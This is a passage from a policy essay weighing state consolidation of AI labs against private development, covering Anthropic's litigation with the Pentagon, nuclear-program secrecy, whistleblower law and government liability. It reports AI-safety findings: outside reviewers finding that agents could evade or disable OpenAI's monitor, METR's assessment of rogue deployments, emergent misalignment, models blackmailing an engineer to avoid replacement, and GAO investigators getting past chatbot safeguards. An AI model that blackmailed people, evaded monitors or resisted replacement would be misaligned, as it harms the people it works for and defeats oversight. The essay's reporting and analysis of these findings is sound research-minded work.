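Anthropic sued on March 9. Lin ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its public criticism, and the Fifth Amendment by giving it no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that the designation violated the statute it relied on, which concerns covert sabotage, not open disagreement over a contract. Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation. The government dropped that argument during the case because Anthropic cannot access or change a model once it is running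 on military systems. Lin also thought Hegseth's threat to declare the company essential was hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage.

Lin's ruling bars the department from punishing a company for arguing publicly about its terms. It does not give labs a right to set limits on military use, and the department may still choose another supplier if it dislikes a company's terms.

### The second case

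Hegseth had also designated Anthropic under a second procurement law, which sends challenges straight to the federal appeals court in Washington. In April the court refused to suspend that designation while it considered the case. In its order, reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), the court said Anthropic's refusal had prompted the designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges thought financial harm to one company mattered less than keeping courts out of the military's AI purchases during an active conflict.

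At a hearing in May, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson called the designation "a spectacular overreach by the government", while Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). On September 25 the court upheld the designation 2–1, with Henderson dissenting. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority found it reasonable to designate Anthropic after the company refused the two uses, and rejected the claim of retaliation. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" could cause important military operations to fail.

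On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* summarized the company's argument that the ruling leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. The court had not announced a decision by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree. The full court has reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

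The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* lists the San Francisco case as closed on the day of Lin's judgment, although Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* said the government was expected to appeal. Lin blocked the government-wide ban and the order to contractors, but the Washington ruling still lets the Pentagon exclude Anthropic from military contracts under the second law.

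### Refusing and suing

Anthropic refused a demand from the secretary of defense and took him to court, neither of which a government laboratory could have done. If Claude had belonged to a state project, a director who thought it too unreliable for autonomous weapons could have objected internally. But once the president had decided, the director would have had to comply or resign, and the president could have appointed someone more willing. A unit of the executive branch generally can't sue the officials above it for overruling its judgment.

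The staff of a state project would also have less freedom to make the argument publicly. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California explained that the government may restrict its employees' speech in ways that would be unconstitutional for anyone else. Judge Lin declined to apply that looser standard for the government to Anthropic's case, because the government had done far more than end a contract.

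But Anthropic's refusal may not have kept AI out of either use. Hegseth told Amodei that the department had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns, and within hours of the break OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon. OpenAI and the department said they had agreed on a "safety layer", which Amodei reportedly called "safety theater" in a message to his staff. One lab's refusal can't keep AI out of a dangerous use if another lab will supply a comparable model, and another usually will when private labs are racing each other.

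Refusing was also expensive for Anthropic, which estimated that the full set of measures would reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Thirty-eight people who work at major AI companies told the court that the government's actions could discourage professional debate about catastrophic misuse, which safety advocates need. If the Washington ruling stands, other labs will have more reason to agree to government demands in private. A private lab would then be less free to refuse, though still freer than a government director whom the president can replace in a day.

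Anthropic's dispute with the military shows that officials may punish a lab for restricting how they use a finished model. It is only indirect evidence of how they would treat the safety work that matters most for preventing catastrophe, such as a researcher's attempt to halt a training run, because Anthropic had not asked to delay a new model.

Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act deserves more attention from opponents of consolidation than it has received. An order to supply Claude without restrictions would have let officials, rather than Anthropic, decide about access, even though the company would have stayed privately owned. Hegseth didn't carry out the threat, so no court has decided whether the act lets the government rewrite a lab's terms of use or force the lab to retrain a model.

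### Production and safety at Rocky Flats

The history of nuclear weapons production is a better test of how a government program treats safety when safety slows output. From 1952 to 1989, the Rocky Flats plant near Denver made the plutonium cores of American nuclear weapons. The government owned the plant and hired companies to run it, first Dow Chemical and later Rockwell.

Plutonium can catch fire on contact with air. In 1957 a fire destroyed the filters that cleaned the plant's exhaust, and plutonium escaped. In 1969 a larger fire spread through flammable shielding around the production lines and came close to breaking through the roof, which could have contaminated parts of the Denver area. The plant kept making weapons parts for another twenty years.

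In June 1989, FBI agents raided Rocky Flats to look for evidence of environmental crimes. Rockwell sued the Energy Department that September, arguing that it could not fulfill its contract without breaking waste laws. It pleaded guilty to ten violations in 1992 and paid an $18.5 million fine.

Three weeks after the raid, Energy Secretary James Watkins admitted that his department had long treated weapons production and a safe environment as incompatible goals. He ordered that at least 51% of a contractor's available bonus depend on its environmental, health and safety performance. The old bonuses had given more weight to production, so managers who stopped a line to fix a hazard could expect to cost their company money.

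This is strong evidence that a government program that exists to produce weapons can put production ahead of safety for decades. It also weakens the argument that a civilian agency would solve the problem. Congress moved nuclear weapons production from the Army to the civilian Atomic Energy Commission in 1946. Civilian agencies were responsible for Rocky Flats the whole time it operated, but they still had to meet the military's demand for warheads.

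But the main victims at Rocky Flats were workers and neighbors. The contamination didn't make the warheads less useful, so officials could neglect it and still succeed at their main task. An AI system that ignored its operators would be a military failure as well as a danger to everyone else, which gives commanders a reason to take that risk more seriously.

### Where armed forces have been careful

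Nuclear weapon designers talk about an "always/never" problem. A bomb must always work when the president orders its use and never explode otherwise. Since 1968, American standards have required that the chance of an accidental nuclear explosion stay below one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, and below one in a million in an accident such as a fire or plane crash.

To meet those standards, engineers at Sandia National Laboratories put the parts that set off the weapon behind a barrier that blocks stray electricity. A switch called a strong link lets power through only after it receives a specific signal that an accident is very unlikely to produce. Other components, called weak links, fail early in a fire or crash, so the weapon becomes unusable before the strong link can fail. Many weapons also have coded locks against unauthorized use. American nuclear weapons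 have been in dozens of serious accidents, and none has caused a nuclear explosion.

That record is partly due to luck. In 1961 a B-52 bomber broke apart over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and one of its two hydrogen bombs went through most of its arming sequence. A Sandia engineer later concluded that one simple switch had prevented a catastrophe. After Sandia developed the safer design in the 1970s, Sandia manager Bob Peurifoy spent years trying to persuade officials to refit or retire older weapons. The Air Force was reluctant to pay for the changes, and bombers stood on alert with older weapons until about 1990.

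The Navy's nuclear reactors are a better example of military care. They have operated at sea since 1955 without a reactor accident. The program's director serves an eight-year term and reports to both the Navy and the Energy Department, so an impatient admiral can't easily overrule the director on safety. A program under military control can therefore be careful, and a charter for a state AI project could copy much of this arrangement.

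Armed forces also routinely test what they buy. The department and outside cloud companies tested each new version of Claude before military use, without Anthropic's supervision. In 1983 Congress created an independent office to report on whether major weapons work under realistic conditions. However, Hegseth cut that office's staff by about half in May 2025.

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, adds further checks. Under the 2023 version, the weapons must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise appropriate human judgment over the use of force, and they must undergo realistic testing. Many also need approval from senior officials before development and again before deployment. The directive doesn't ban autonomous weapons, and the deputy secretary can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. Because the directive is department policy,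 Hegseth's order to bring existing AI guidance into line with his strategy could weaken it without a vote in Congress.

These examples suggest that a defense-run lab would invest heavily in making AI systems obey their operators. That is a large part of alignment, and a well-funded military program might do it better than a company in a hurry. But nuclear engineers knew what kind of accident they had to prevent and could test how a switch behaved in a fire. Nobody knows how to show that a highly capable AI system has less than a one-in-a-million chance of pursuing hidden goals. Researchers who can't quantify a danger will find it harder to persuade an officer to accept a measurable delay.

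Defense officials may also disagree with safety researchers about what makes a model safe. Developers may want it to refuse some orders, such as helping with an illegal seizure of power, while Katsas and Hegseth treated built-in limits as a danger to soldiers. They have a point, because a system that stops working in combat can get people killed. But a lab that worked only for the military would have a strong incentive to remove such limits, and nobody outside its chain of command would have to agree.

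### Military and commercial pressure

Keeping labs private would not free them from military priorities. Anthropic accepted nearly everything the Pentagon asked for, and its rivals seem to have accepted more. Commercial pressure can also be harsher than military pressure in ordinary times. A fighter aircraft may spend a decade in development and testing, while AI companies release new models every few months and have weakened their promises to pause. A defense project with a secure budget and no customers to win might well move more slowly than OpenAI does now.

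In a crisis, officials who fall behind China may believe they are losing a war, whereas a company that falls behind loses money. Officials can also describe any delay as a threat to the country. The Rocky Flats nuclear weapons plant operated under this pressure for most of the Cold War. A state AI project would probably be least careful when tension with China was high, which is also when a government is most likely to create one.

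Congress could reduce this danger by writing safety tests into law, so that a board like Hegseth's could not waive them, and by giving a safety director a long term and the power to stop a training run. The director would need more power than the independent safety board that Congress created for the nuclear weapons plants in 1988. That board can investigate and make recommendations, but the energy secretary can reject them.

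## Secrecy and outside scrutiny

A safety board that officials can overrule still has some influence if it can tell the public what it found. In a state project the board might have to keep quiet, because officials would probably classify much of what the project learned about its own models. Classified information is legally restricted to people with a security clearance and a need to know. Opponents of consolidation fear that classification would end most outside scrutiny, which comes from researchers, auditors, journalists and courts that the lab doesn't control.

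### How classification works

Executive Order 13526, which President Obama issued in 2009, sets the main rules for classifying information. The president, the heads of certain agencies and the officials they authorize may classify information if they can describe how its release would damage national security. They mark it confidential if they expect damage, secret if they expect serious damage, and top secret if they expect exceptionally grave damage. Eligible subjects include weapons, intelligence, the weaknesses of important systems, and scientific matters that affect national security. A report showing that a military AI model can deceive its operators would easily qualify for classification.

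Anyone who uses a classified fact in a new document has to classify that document too, so one decision to classify a model's capabilities could cover every later test report that mentions them.

To read such a report, a person must sign a nondisclosure agreement and hold a security clearance, which can take months of background checks. They must also need the report for their work, a requirement called "need to know". A safety researcher on one team of a state project might therefore not be allowed to see another team's failed tests.

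The order applies only to information that the government owns, produces or controls. OpenAI can publish nearly anything about its own models today, except what it learns through classified work or what export rules cover. In a state project, the staff's findings would belong to the government from the start. The same could be true of a private lab's work under a classified contract, so this secrecy can begin well before the government takes ownership of a lab.

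Nuclear research has a stricter rule. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 and its 1954 successor, "restricted data" includes all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of nuclear material, and on its use to generate energy, unless officials have released it. Lawyers call this information "born secret" because a new discovery in these fields is secret from the moment somebody makes it, without anyone deciding to classify it.

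The government has applied this rule to people who never worked for it. In 1979 it obtained a court order stopping the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The journalist Howard Morland had pieced the article together from interviews and unclassified sources. The government dropped the case after other publications printed similar material, so no higher court decided whether the rule is constitutional.

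AI has no legal equivalent of restricted data in the nuclear field. If Congress created one, a university researcher who discovered a dangerous capability might break the law by describing it. Without such a law, a state project could hide its own findings but could not stop outsiders from studying models whose weights anyone can download. Advocates negotiating over a takeover should care a great deal about whether it comes with such a law.

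### What outsiders find now

In July 2026 OpenAI let two outside researchers examine the system it uses to watch its own AI agents for signs of misalignment. One worked for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the dangers of advanced AI, and the other for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reports that for three weeks the researchers could read OpenAI's internal code and documents, including the monitor's instructions, and that they interviewed about a dozen employees.

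METR found several gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring. Some agent activity escaped the monitor, and an agent could in principle have avoided or disabled it. OpenAI has since said it patched all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but METR has not verified this, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026). OpenAI also said in October that it now monitors every reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) for models at least as capable as its GPT-6 Astra.

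OpenAI's staff had strong reasons to make the monitor work, yet two outside reviewers found new problems in three weeks. This is good evidence that outside review helps, but weaker evidence of independence, because OpenAI chose to let the reviewers in and the public has not seen the 61-page report it received. The reviewers examined the system as it stood on July 21 and did not evaluate changes already in progress.

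METR also did a larger assessment, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to internal models. METR examined whether the companies' AI agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could on a small scale, but could not yet make one very hard to stop. Nobody outside the four companies could have made this assessment without their cooperation.

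Other discoveries need much less access. In February 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues, who were outside OpenAI, trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure computer code through a service the company sells to its customers. The resulting model gave disturbing answers to about 20% of unrelated questions, including claims that AI should enslave humans. OpenAI's researchers later reproduced the effect. Their access to the model's internals helped them trace it to a pattern inside the model, and they found that a little more training on good examples could reverse it.

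Labs also publish system cards, long documents that describe how they tested a new model and what went wrong. Anthropic's May 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 described a test in which the model read that a fictional engineer planned to replace it and was having an affair. The model often threatened to reveal the affair. Apollo Research, an outside testing group, had advised against releasing an early version of the model because it deceived people too readily.

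In June 2025 Anthropic ran a blackmail test similar to the one in that card on models from several companies. In one version, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash resorted to blackmail 96% of the time, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 79%. Without this comparison, a reader of the card might have concluded that Claude was unusually dangerous. Two months later Anthropic and OpenAI published the results of running their safety tests on each other's models. Rivals can check each other this way only if they have access to each other's models.

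A government can also provide useful scrutiny from outside the labs. In November 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, reported test results for ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok that the companies had no power to classify. Dille (2026), in *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds*, reports that the platforms' safeguards failed to stop GAO investigators from developing detailed plans for attacks.

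After consolidation, the METR review could continue if the reviewers got clearances, but most foreign researchers would be excluded, and officials could stop the reviewers from publishing anything. Customer research would continue only on models that the project released. A project that aims for useful products, like the one Schneier and his co-author propose, might release many models, while one racing China might release none of its best. Since that project would include every American lab, there would be no comparable rival in the country to repeat its tests.

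### Secret testing under the June 2026 order

The government has already brought some of this secrecy to AI without taking over a lab. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which directs officials to develop a classified process for measuring the hacking abilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts electronic spying, determines which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Participation is voluntary, and the order rules out using this part of it to create mandatory licensing.

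There are good reasons to keep part of such a process secret. A Council on Foreign Relations analysis describes the order as an attempt to give defenders early access to powerful hacking tools while delaying adversaries. A developer could also use a published benchmark to train a model to score just below the threshold.

But officials withheld more than the order required. The order classified the benchmarking, not the voluntary framework for how companies and the government work together, yet officials decided not to publish the framework when they finished it in August. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), a White House official said the fact that things are unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

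Sources told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the framework applies to closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks but doesn't clearly define either. Companies that the White House hadn't invited to its meetings still didn't know the details. Fortune (2026) reported that the public and much of the industry didn't know which models were included or who the trusted partners were. The NSA's deputy director would not say which companies had joined (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

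The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the records under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request documents from federal agencies. The government produced 132 pages in September. Marcus (2026) wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that "very partly" was a fairer description. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration later refused to hand over key documents despite an agreement with the nonprofit.

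At about the same time, the administration stopped a civilian testing body from publishing its assessments of frontier models. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had been publishing its results until the instruction came in June, as Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* recounts. Gizmodo, summarizing a Wall Street Journal report, named National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of the officials who gave the instruction. Senator Ted Budd (2026) wrote to Cairncross about the reports on June 30.

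The halt was partial. NIST, the standards institute that houses CAISI, lists later news items on GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, two models from the Chinese company Z.ai. But it is easier for an American government to publish the flaws of a foreign competitor's models than those of its own, which is what officials would be asked to do under a state project.

Dean Ball, the main staff author of the Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan, has criticized the June order since the president signed it. He is now OpenAI's head of strategic futures, according to Axios' *Top Pentagon official blasts OpenAI's Dean Ball*. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, an interview from shortly before he started the job, he warned of a future in which the government controls who can use frontier models and the public doesn't know what the best ones can do. He said he would object no matter who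 was president, and he praised the NSA's technical skill.

Ball's argument is partly about civil liberties and partly about the quality of decisions. He compares a society to a computer with many processors working in parallel, because researchers, companies, legislators and ordinary users all learn different things about a new technology. If about 20 officials, most with little background in AI, make the decisions in private, they lose that help and have to rediscover what people outside worked out years ago.

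Ball's employer has a financial interest in the question. In an essay that Willison (2026) excerpted in June, Ball wrote that labs recover much of a model's cost in its first few months on the market, so every week of delay hurts them. He may therefore see the drawbacks of government review more clearly than its benefits. But a commercial motive doesn't make him wrong about secrecy, and officials later withheld an unclassified framework, which fits his prediction well.

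Ball wants the public to know what frontier models can do and, as far as possible, to use them. Safety advocates can accept the first aim without accepting the second. An advocate might want a model with dangerous hacking skills kept from the public for months but still want its test results published. Publishing the results is much more relevant to preventing catastrophe than giving the public access, because critics can use the results to argue for a delay.

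The June order does not consolidate the labs, because they may decline to take part. Ropes & Gray (2026), a law firm, warned that the order's voluntary terms could still have mandatory implications. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, argues that decisions about who may use frontier models are quietly moving out of open politics. Both developments make the private race look less open than its defenders suggest, and keeping the labs private would not reverse them.

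### Employees and officials who speak out

Outside scrutiny of a lab often begins with a report from an employee. Employees of private labs who report dangers now have some legal protection, most clearly under SB 53, a California law that took effect in January 2026. It protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A lab may not punish them for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a specific and substantial danger to public safety from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

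This protection doesn't cover most engineers or employees who go to a newspaper. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in 2025, would protect a wider group, including contractors, and cover reports to Congress. An employee who suffered retaliation could complain to the Labor Department and later sue. The bill would not protect leaks to the press either.

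A federal project would probably escape SB 53, since a state can't directly regulate the federal government without Congress's permission. Its staff would instead be subject to the rules for people with security clearances, including the Espionage Act of 1917. Anyone who deliberately gives national defense information to a person not entitled to it can go to prison for up to ten years. The act has no exception for disclosures that serve the public interest. In 2018 Reality Winner, an NSA contractor, was sentenced to five years and three months in prison for sending a news website one classified report about Russian hacking.

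Some officials also have a lifelong duty to submit their writing for government review before they publish it. Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, published a book about the fall of Saigon in 1977 without submitting it. The government didn't argue that the book contained classified information, but in 1980 the Supreme Court still let the government take all his profits. A former safety researcher at a state project could face the same rule, even for an article that contained no secrets.

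Cleared staff have a legal route to Congress. Under a 1998 law, an employee of an intelligence agency can take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it seems credible. The agency's head then has seven days to send it to the congressional intelligence committees. The law's definition of an urgent concern excludes differences of opinion about public policy. If an employee warned that a model wasn't safe enough to train, officials could dismiss the warning as a policy disagreement.

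In 2019 an intelligence official used this route to complain about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine. Inspector General Michael Atkinson found the complaint credible, but the acting director of national intelligence withheld it from Congress for weeks on the Justice Department's advice. Congress received it only after Atkinson told lawmakers it existed, and the House went on to impeach the president. Trump fired Atkinson the following April over his handling of the complaint.

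| Situation | Safety employee at a private lab in California | Cleared official at an intelligence agency |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting a danger | Managers, the state attorney general or federal authorities | Managers, an inspector general, then congressional committees |
| Telling a reporter | Risks dismissal, a lawsuit and sometimes a trade-secrets charge | Risks up to ten years in prison if the information concerns national defense |
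| Writing about the work after leaving | Must respect confidentiality agreements | Often must submit the text for government review |
| Facing retaliation | Can sue the company | Must usually appeal within the executive branch |

An agency can also suspend an official's clearance, which often ends the person's career there. Since a 1988 Supreme Court decision, judges have rarely questioned the reasons for such suspensions. Congress could better protect AI researchers on a state project by giving them rights similar to those it already gives employees of Energy Department nuclear contractors who report safety problems. Even generous protection would probably not let researchers give classified test results to a newspaper.

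Consolidation would affect journalists mainly through their sources. In 2024 the reporter Kelsey Piper revealed in Vox that OpenAI had pressed departing staff to sign lifelong promises not to criticize it, and that those who refused risked losing their shares. OpenAI dropped the practice within days. The former employees who helped her risked a lot of money, but not the espionage charges that sources in a government project could face.

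The First Amendment gives the press stronger protection. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. The Justice Department has never convicted a traditional news organization under the Espionage Act for publishing secrets, though the WikiLeaks founder Julian Assange pleaded guilty in 2024 to conspiring to violate it. Leak investigations can still involve reporters. In January 2026 FBI agents searched the home of the Washington Post reporter Hannah Natanson during a case against a government contractor accused of keeping classified documents.

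Consolidation would help reporters in one way, because the Freedom of Information Act applies to federal agencies and not to private companies. Nobody can use it to demand OpenAI's internal emails, while a state project would have to answer requests and justify its refusals in court. But agencies may withhold properly classified records, and Protect Democracy's experience with the testing framework suggests that getting even unclassified ones could require a lawsuit.

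### What officials hid in 1947

Critics of state secrecy often say that governments use it to hide their failures. The early American nuclear program offers unusually direct evidence of this, because some of its officials wrote down their reasons for keeping information secret. President Clinton created the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments in 1994 to investigate what government-sponsored doctors had done during the Cold War, and the committee published the documents it found.

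Between 1945 and 1947, doctors working for the atomic bomb program injected plutonium into 18 hospital patients to learn how the body retains it. Almost none of the patients knew what they were receiving. At first the secrecy had a military purpose, since even the word "plutonium" was classified during the war.

In a memo on human experiments dated April 17, 1947, Colonel O. G. Haywood of the Atomic Energy Commission told officials at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, to release no document about the experiments that "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits", and to mark such documents "secret". He didn't mention any danger that a foreign country would learn something useful.

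Haywood's attitude extended to ordinary safety problems. The committee also found a 1947 memo from Oak Ridge objecting to releasing papers on contaminated soil and water and on hazards to employees. The writer complained that such papers led to more insurance claims, worse labor relations and hostile public opinion. Officials wanted to withhold information that workers and neighbors might have used to protect themselves.

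The public did not learn the patients' names for more than four decades, and by then the patients were dead. Eileen Welsome, a reporter for the Albuquerque Tribune, identified several of them in 1993, and Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary then began opening her department's records.

These documents prove that officials in a secret weapons program used classification to avoid lawsuits and criticism. They don't show how often officials do this now. Executive Order 13526 forbids classifying information to conceal violations of law, inefficiency or administrative error, or to prevent embarrassment. Earlier presidents adopted similar bans from the 1970s onward. Employees with security clearances may challenge a classification they think breaks this rule. But the rule relies on insiders to enforce it, since outsiders can't easily challenge the classification of a document they don't know exists.

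Private companies have the same motives for secrecy as Haywood. Tobacco companies hid what they knew about cancer for decades because they feared lawsuits and public opinion. A frontier lab that found a serious flaw in its best model might do the same, especially before a stock offering. But the government has stronger legal tools for keeping secrets. Plaintiffs eventually forced the tobacco companies to hand over millions of pages of documents, whereas the government can ask a judge to keep evidence out of court under the state secrets privilege. A company also can't threaten an employee with the Espionage Act for describing a commercial product.

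### Private secrecy and cleared reviewers

Supporters of consolidation can reply that frontier labs are already secretive about the models that matter most. Labs use their newest systems internally before anyone outside can test them. Ball expects that the most consequential decisions, such as how far to let AI improve its successors, will increasingly come before any public release. Outside scrutiny can also depend on a lab's choice, as it did when OpenAI invited METR in.

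In September 2026, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which includes six reports of unexpected or concerning behavior by its models over the previous six months and a plan for future disclosures. That is more than most companies have offered, but the framework is voluntary, and OpenAI itself investigates the incidents and writes the reports.

The reply is strong for unreleased models. SB 53 narrows the gap a little by requiring large developers to publish safety frameworks and send California regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, though the public doesn't see those summaries. If a state project replaced today's labs, outsiders would lose a great deal of information about released models but perhaps not much about internal ones.

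Some findings are also dangerous to publish. A detailed method for escaping a lab's monitor could help a misaligned agent or a spy, and somebody could learn how to pass a biological weapons test from a published copy. METR published only a shorter account of what its review found. Any sensible arrangement, public or private, will keep some results secret.

The important questions then are how long the secrecy lasts and who can end it. Computer security researchers face the same problem with flaws in widely used software. Google's Project Zero team normally gives the developer 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details, so the developer can't bury it. When an official classifies a document and there is no natural date for releasing it, the official usually sets a date ten years away and may choose one up to 25 years away. If the dangerous period in AI development lasts only a year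 or two, the public would learn about a hidden failure long after the information could have made a difference.

Another argument for consolidation is that reviewers with clearances can see far more than outsiders. This already happens on a small scale. In May, NIST (2026) described new agreements between CAISI and AI companies, which often supply models with safeguards reduced or removed so that evaluators can see what the models can do. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, and academics with ordinary subscriptions have neither kind of access.

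The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, the independent board for the nuclear weapons plants, is a better model for a state AI project and shows that a classified program can have independent scrutiny. It has up to five Senate-confirmed members and a technical staff with clearances. Some of its inspectors work permanently at the most important sites, and they can examine secret facilities that no journalist could enter. The board publishes its recommendations and regular site reports without the classified details.

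In 2018, however, the Energy Department issued an order limiting which facilities and documents the board could see. The board objected, and in 2019 Congress passed a law strengthening its right of access. The dispute ended well because the board could complain in public and Congress had given it a legal basis for doing so.

CAISI had neither advantage in 2026. According to Transformer, the White House removed its new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days, and two months later the administration stopped CAISI's publications. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes strengthening the June order so that the public can rely on verifiable evidence about AI instead of faith in institutions. For a state project, that would require a statute that guarantees reviewers access, gives them the right to publish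 unclassified findings, and strictly limits how long safety results can be kept secret.

Those conditions would remove much of the objection to consolidation. A cleared board could tell the public that a model failed a test, but a skeptical scientist in another country still couldn't repeat the experiment. The board also couldn't easily find out whether the failure came from one project's methods or from the way everyone builds AI. Anthropic answered that question about its models' blackmail behavior in 2025 by testing its competitors' models. After a complete merger, no American competitors would be left to test.

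## Liability and the courts

If a private lab's model injures somebody, a court can make the company pay damages or order it to change what it does. Opponents of consolidation argue that this threat makes labs more careful. They add that federal law would shield a government project from most such rulings, and conclude that the project would take less care.

*The Federal Tort Claims Act (FTCA)*, an overview for Congress (Contino and Kuersten, 2023), says that wrongdoers are made to pay both to deter people from harming others and to compensate the injured. Only deterrence helps to prevent a catastrophe. A government could compensate its victims generously and still run a dangerous project if the people in charge of training and release had no reason to fear a court.

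### When people can sue the government

Sovereign immunity is the rule that people can sue a government only where it has consented. Until 1946, a person injured by a careless federal employee usually had to ask Congress for a special bill. The Federal Tort Claims Act then gave general consent for people to claim damages for a federal employee's negligence in most situations where state law would hold a private person liable. If a federal AI project's delivery driver carelessly hit a cyclist, the cyclist could sue.

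The government's consent to be sued has many limits, and the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Tort Claims Act (FTCA)* lists several that would matter for AI. Courts can't award punitive damages, which punish reckless companies, or apply strict liability, which makes a company pay for certain harms even if it was careful. The act also excludes claims that arise in a foreign country. If a government project's model shut down hospitals in Brazil, the patients would get nothing under the act, even if the mistake had happened in Virginia.

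The most important limit is the discretionary-function exception, which protects decisions that call for an official's judgment. Under *28 U.S.C. § 2680*, the exception applies "whether or not the discretion involved be abused". The Congressional Research Service explains that Congress didn't want judges to second-guess decisions based on social, economic or political policy.

Courts apply the discretionary function exception when no statute, regulation or policy required the official to take a specific action, and the choice was of a kind that can involve policy judgment. Deciding how long to test a model, or whether to stop a training run, means weighing safety against cost, speed and national defense. Both decisions would almost certainly qualify, and a court would then dismiss the case without considering whether the officials had been careless.

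The exception can cover very large accidents. In 1947 a ship loaded with fertilizer exploded at Texas City, Texas, killing more than 500 people. The fertilizer came from a federal program to help feed countries recovering from the war. A trial judge found that the government had been negligent in making and shipping it. In *Dalehite v. United States* (1953), the Supreme Court ruled 4–3 that the victims could not recover, largely because officials had used their discretion in drawing up the production plan. Congress later voted to compensate them.

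Officials who break a specific rule don't get this protection. In 1988 the Supreme Court allowed a suit over a polio vaccine that had given a baby the disease, because the family claimed that regulators had licensed it without test data that the rules required. Stevens (2017), in *The Federal Tort Claim Act and the discretionary function exception*, argues that Congress never meant to excuse the government from its own safety mandates.

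The government sometimes loses such cases. The Congressional Research Service's *North Dakota v. United States* (2024) describes the state's suit over the Army Corps of Engineers' handling of the Dakota Access Pipeline protests. In 2025 a judge awarded the state nearly $28 million after finding that the Corps had ignored its own mandatory permit procedure. But the Institute for Justice, a libertarian law firm that sues governments, complains that courts have stretched the exception well beyond what Congress intended.

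Whether victims could sue over a state project's release would therefore depend heavily on the wording of its charter. If the charter required only "adequate" testing, officials could decide what counted as adequate and would probably be immune. But victims could sue over a release on day 40 if the charter required 60 days of named tests first.

### Allen v. United States

Between 1951 and 1962 the US government set off about 100 nuclear explosions above ground in Nevada. The wind carried fallout over towns in Nevada, Utah and Arizona while the Atomic Energy Commission assured residents they were safe. Nearly 1,200 people later sued, blaming the fallout for about 500 deaths and injuries.

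Judge Bruce Jenkins tried 24 of the claims as test cases. In May 1984 he ruled that the decision to test bombs was discretionary, but that how officials had protected the neighbors was not. Officials had failed to measure the fallout properly or to tell people about simple precautions such as staying indoors and washing it off.

Jenkins also had to decide which cancers the fallout had caused, though a doctor can't tell a radiation cancer from any other by looking at it. He considered how much radiation each person had probably received, whether radiation was known to cause that kind of cancer, and whether the illness had appeared at the expected time. He ruled against the plaintiffs in 14 of the 24 cases and awarded about $2.7 million in the other ten, most of which involved leukemia.

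In 1987 a federal appeals court reversed the judgment. It held that the Commission had exercised discretion in planning both the tests and the safety program. The plaintiffs couldn't point to a specific rule that the safety staff had broken, so carelessness wasn't enough to make the government liable. Judge Monroe McKay agreed reluctantly, remarking that the old doctrine that the king can do no wrong still applied to the federal government in all but trivial matters.

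In 1990 Congress apologized for the atmospheric nuclear tests in Nevada and offered $50,000 each to people who had lived in certain counties and developed certain cancers. The last of those tests had taken place almost 30 years earlier, and nobody who planned them paid anything.

*Allen* is a close precedent for a state AI project because the victims complained about careless safety work inside a national security program. But a private defendant might not have been much easier to beat, since more than half of the test cases failed on the evidence rather than on immunity.

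### Contractors and indemnities

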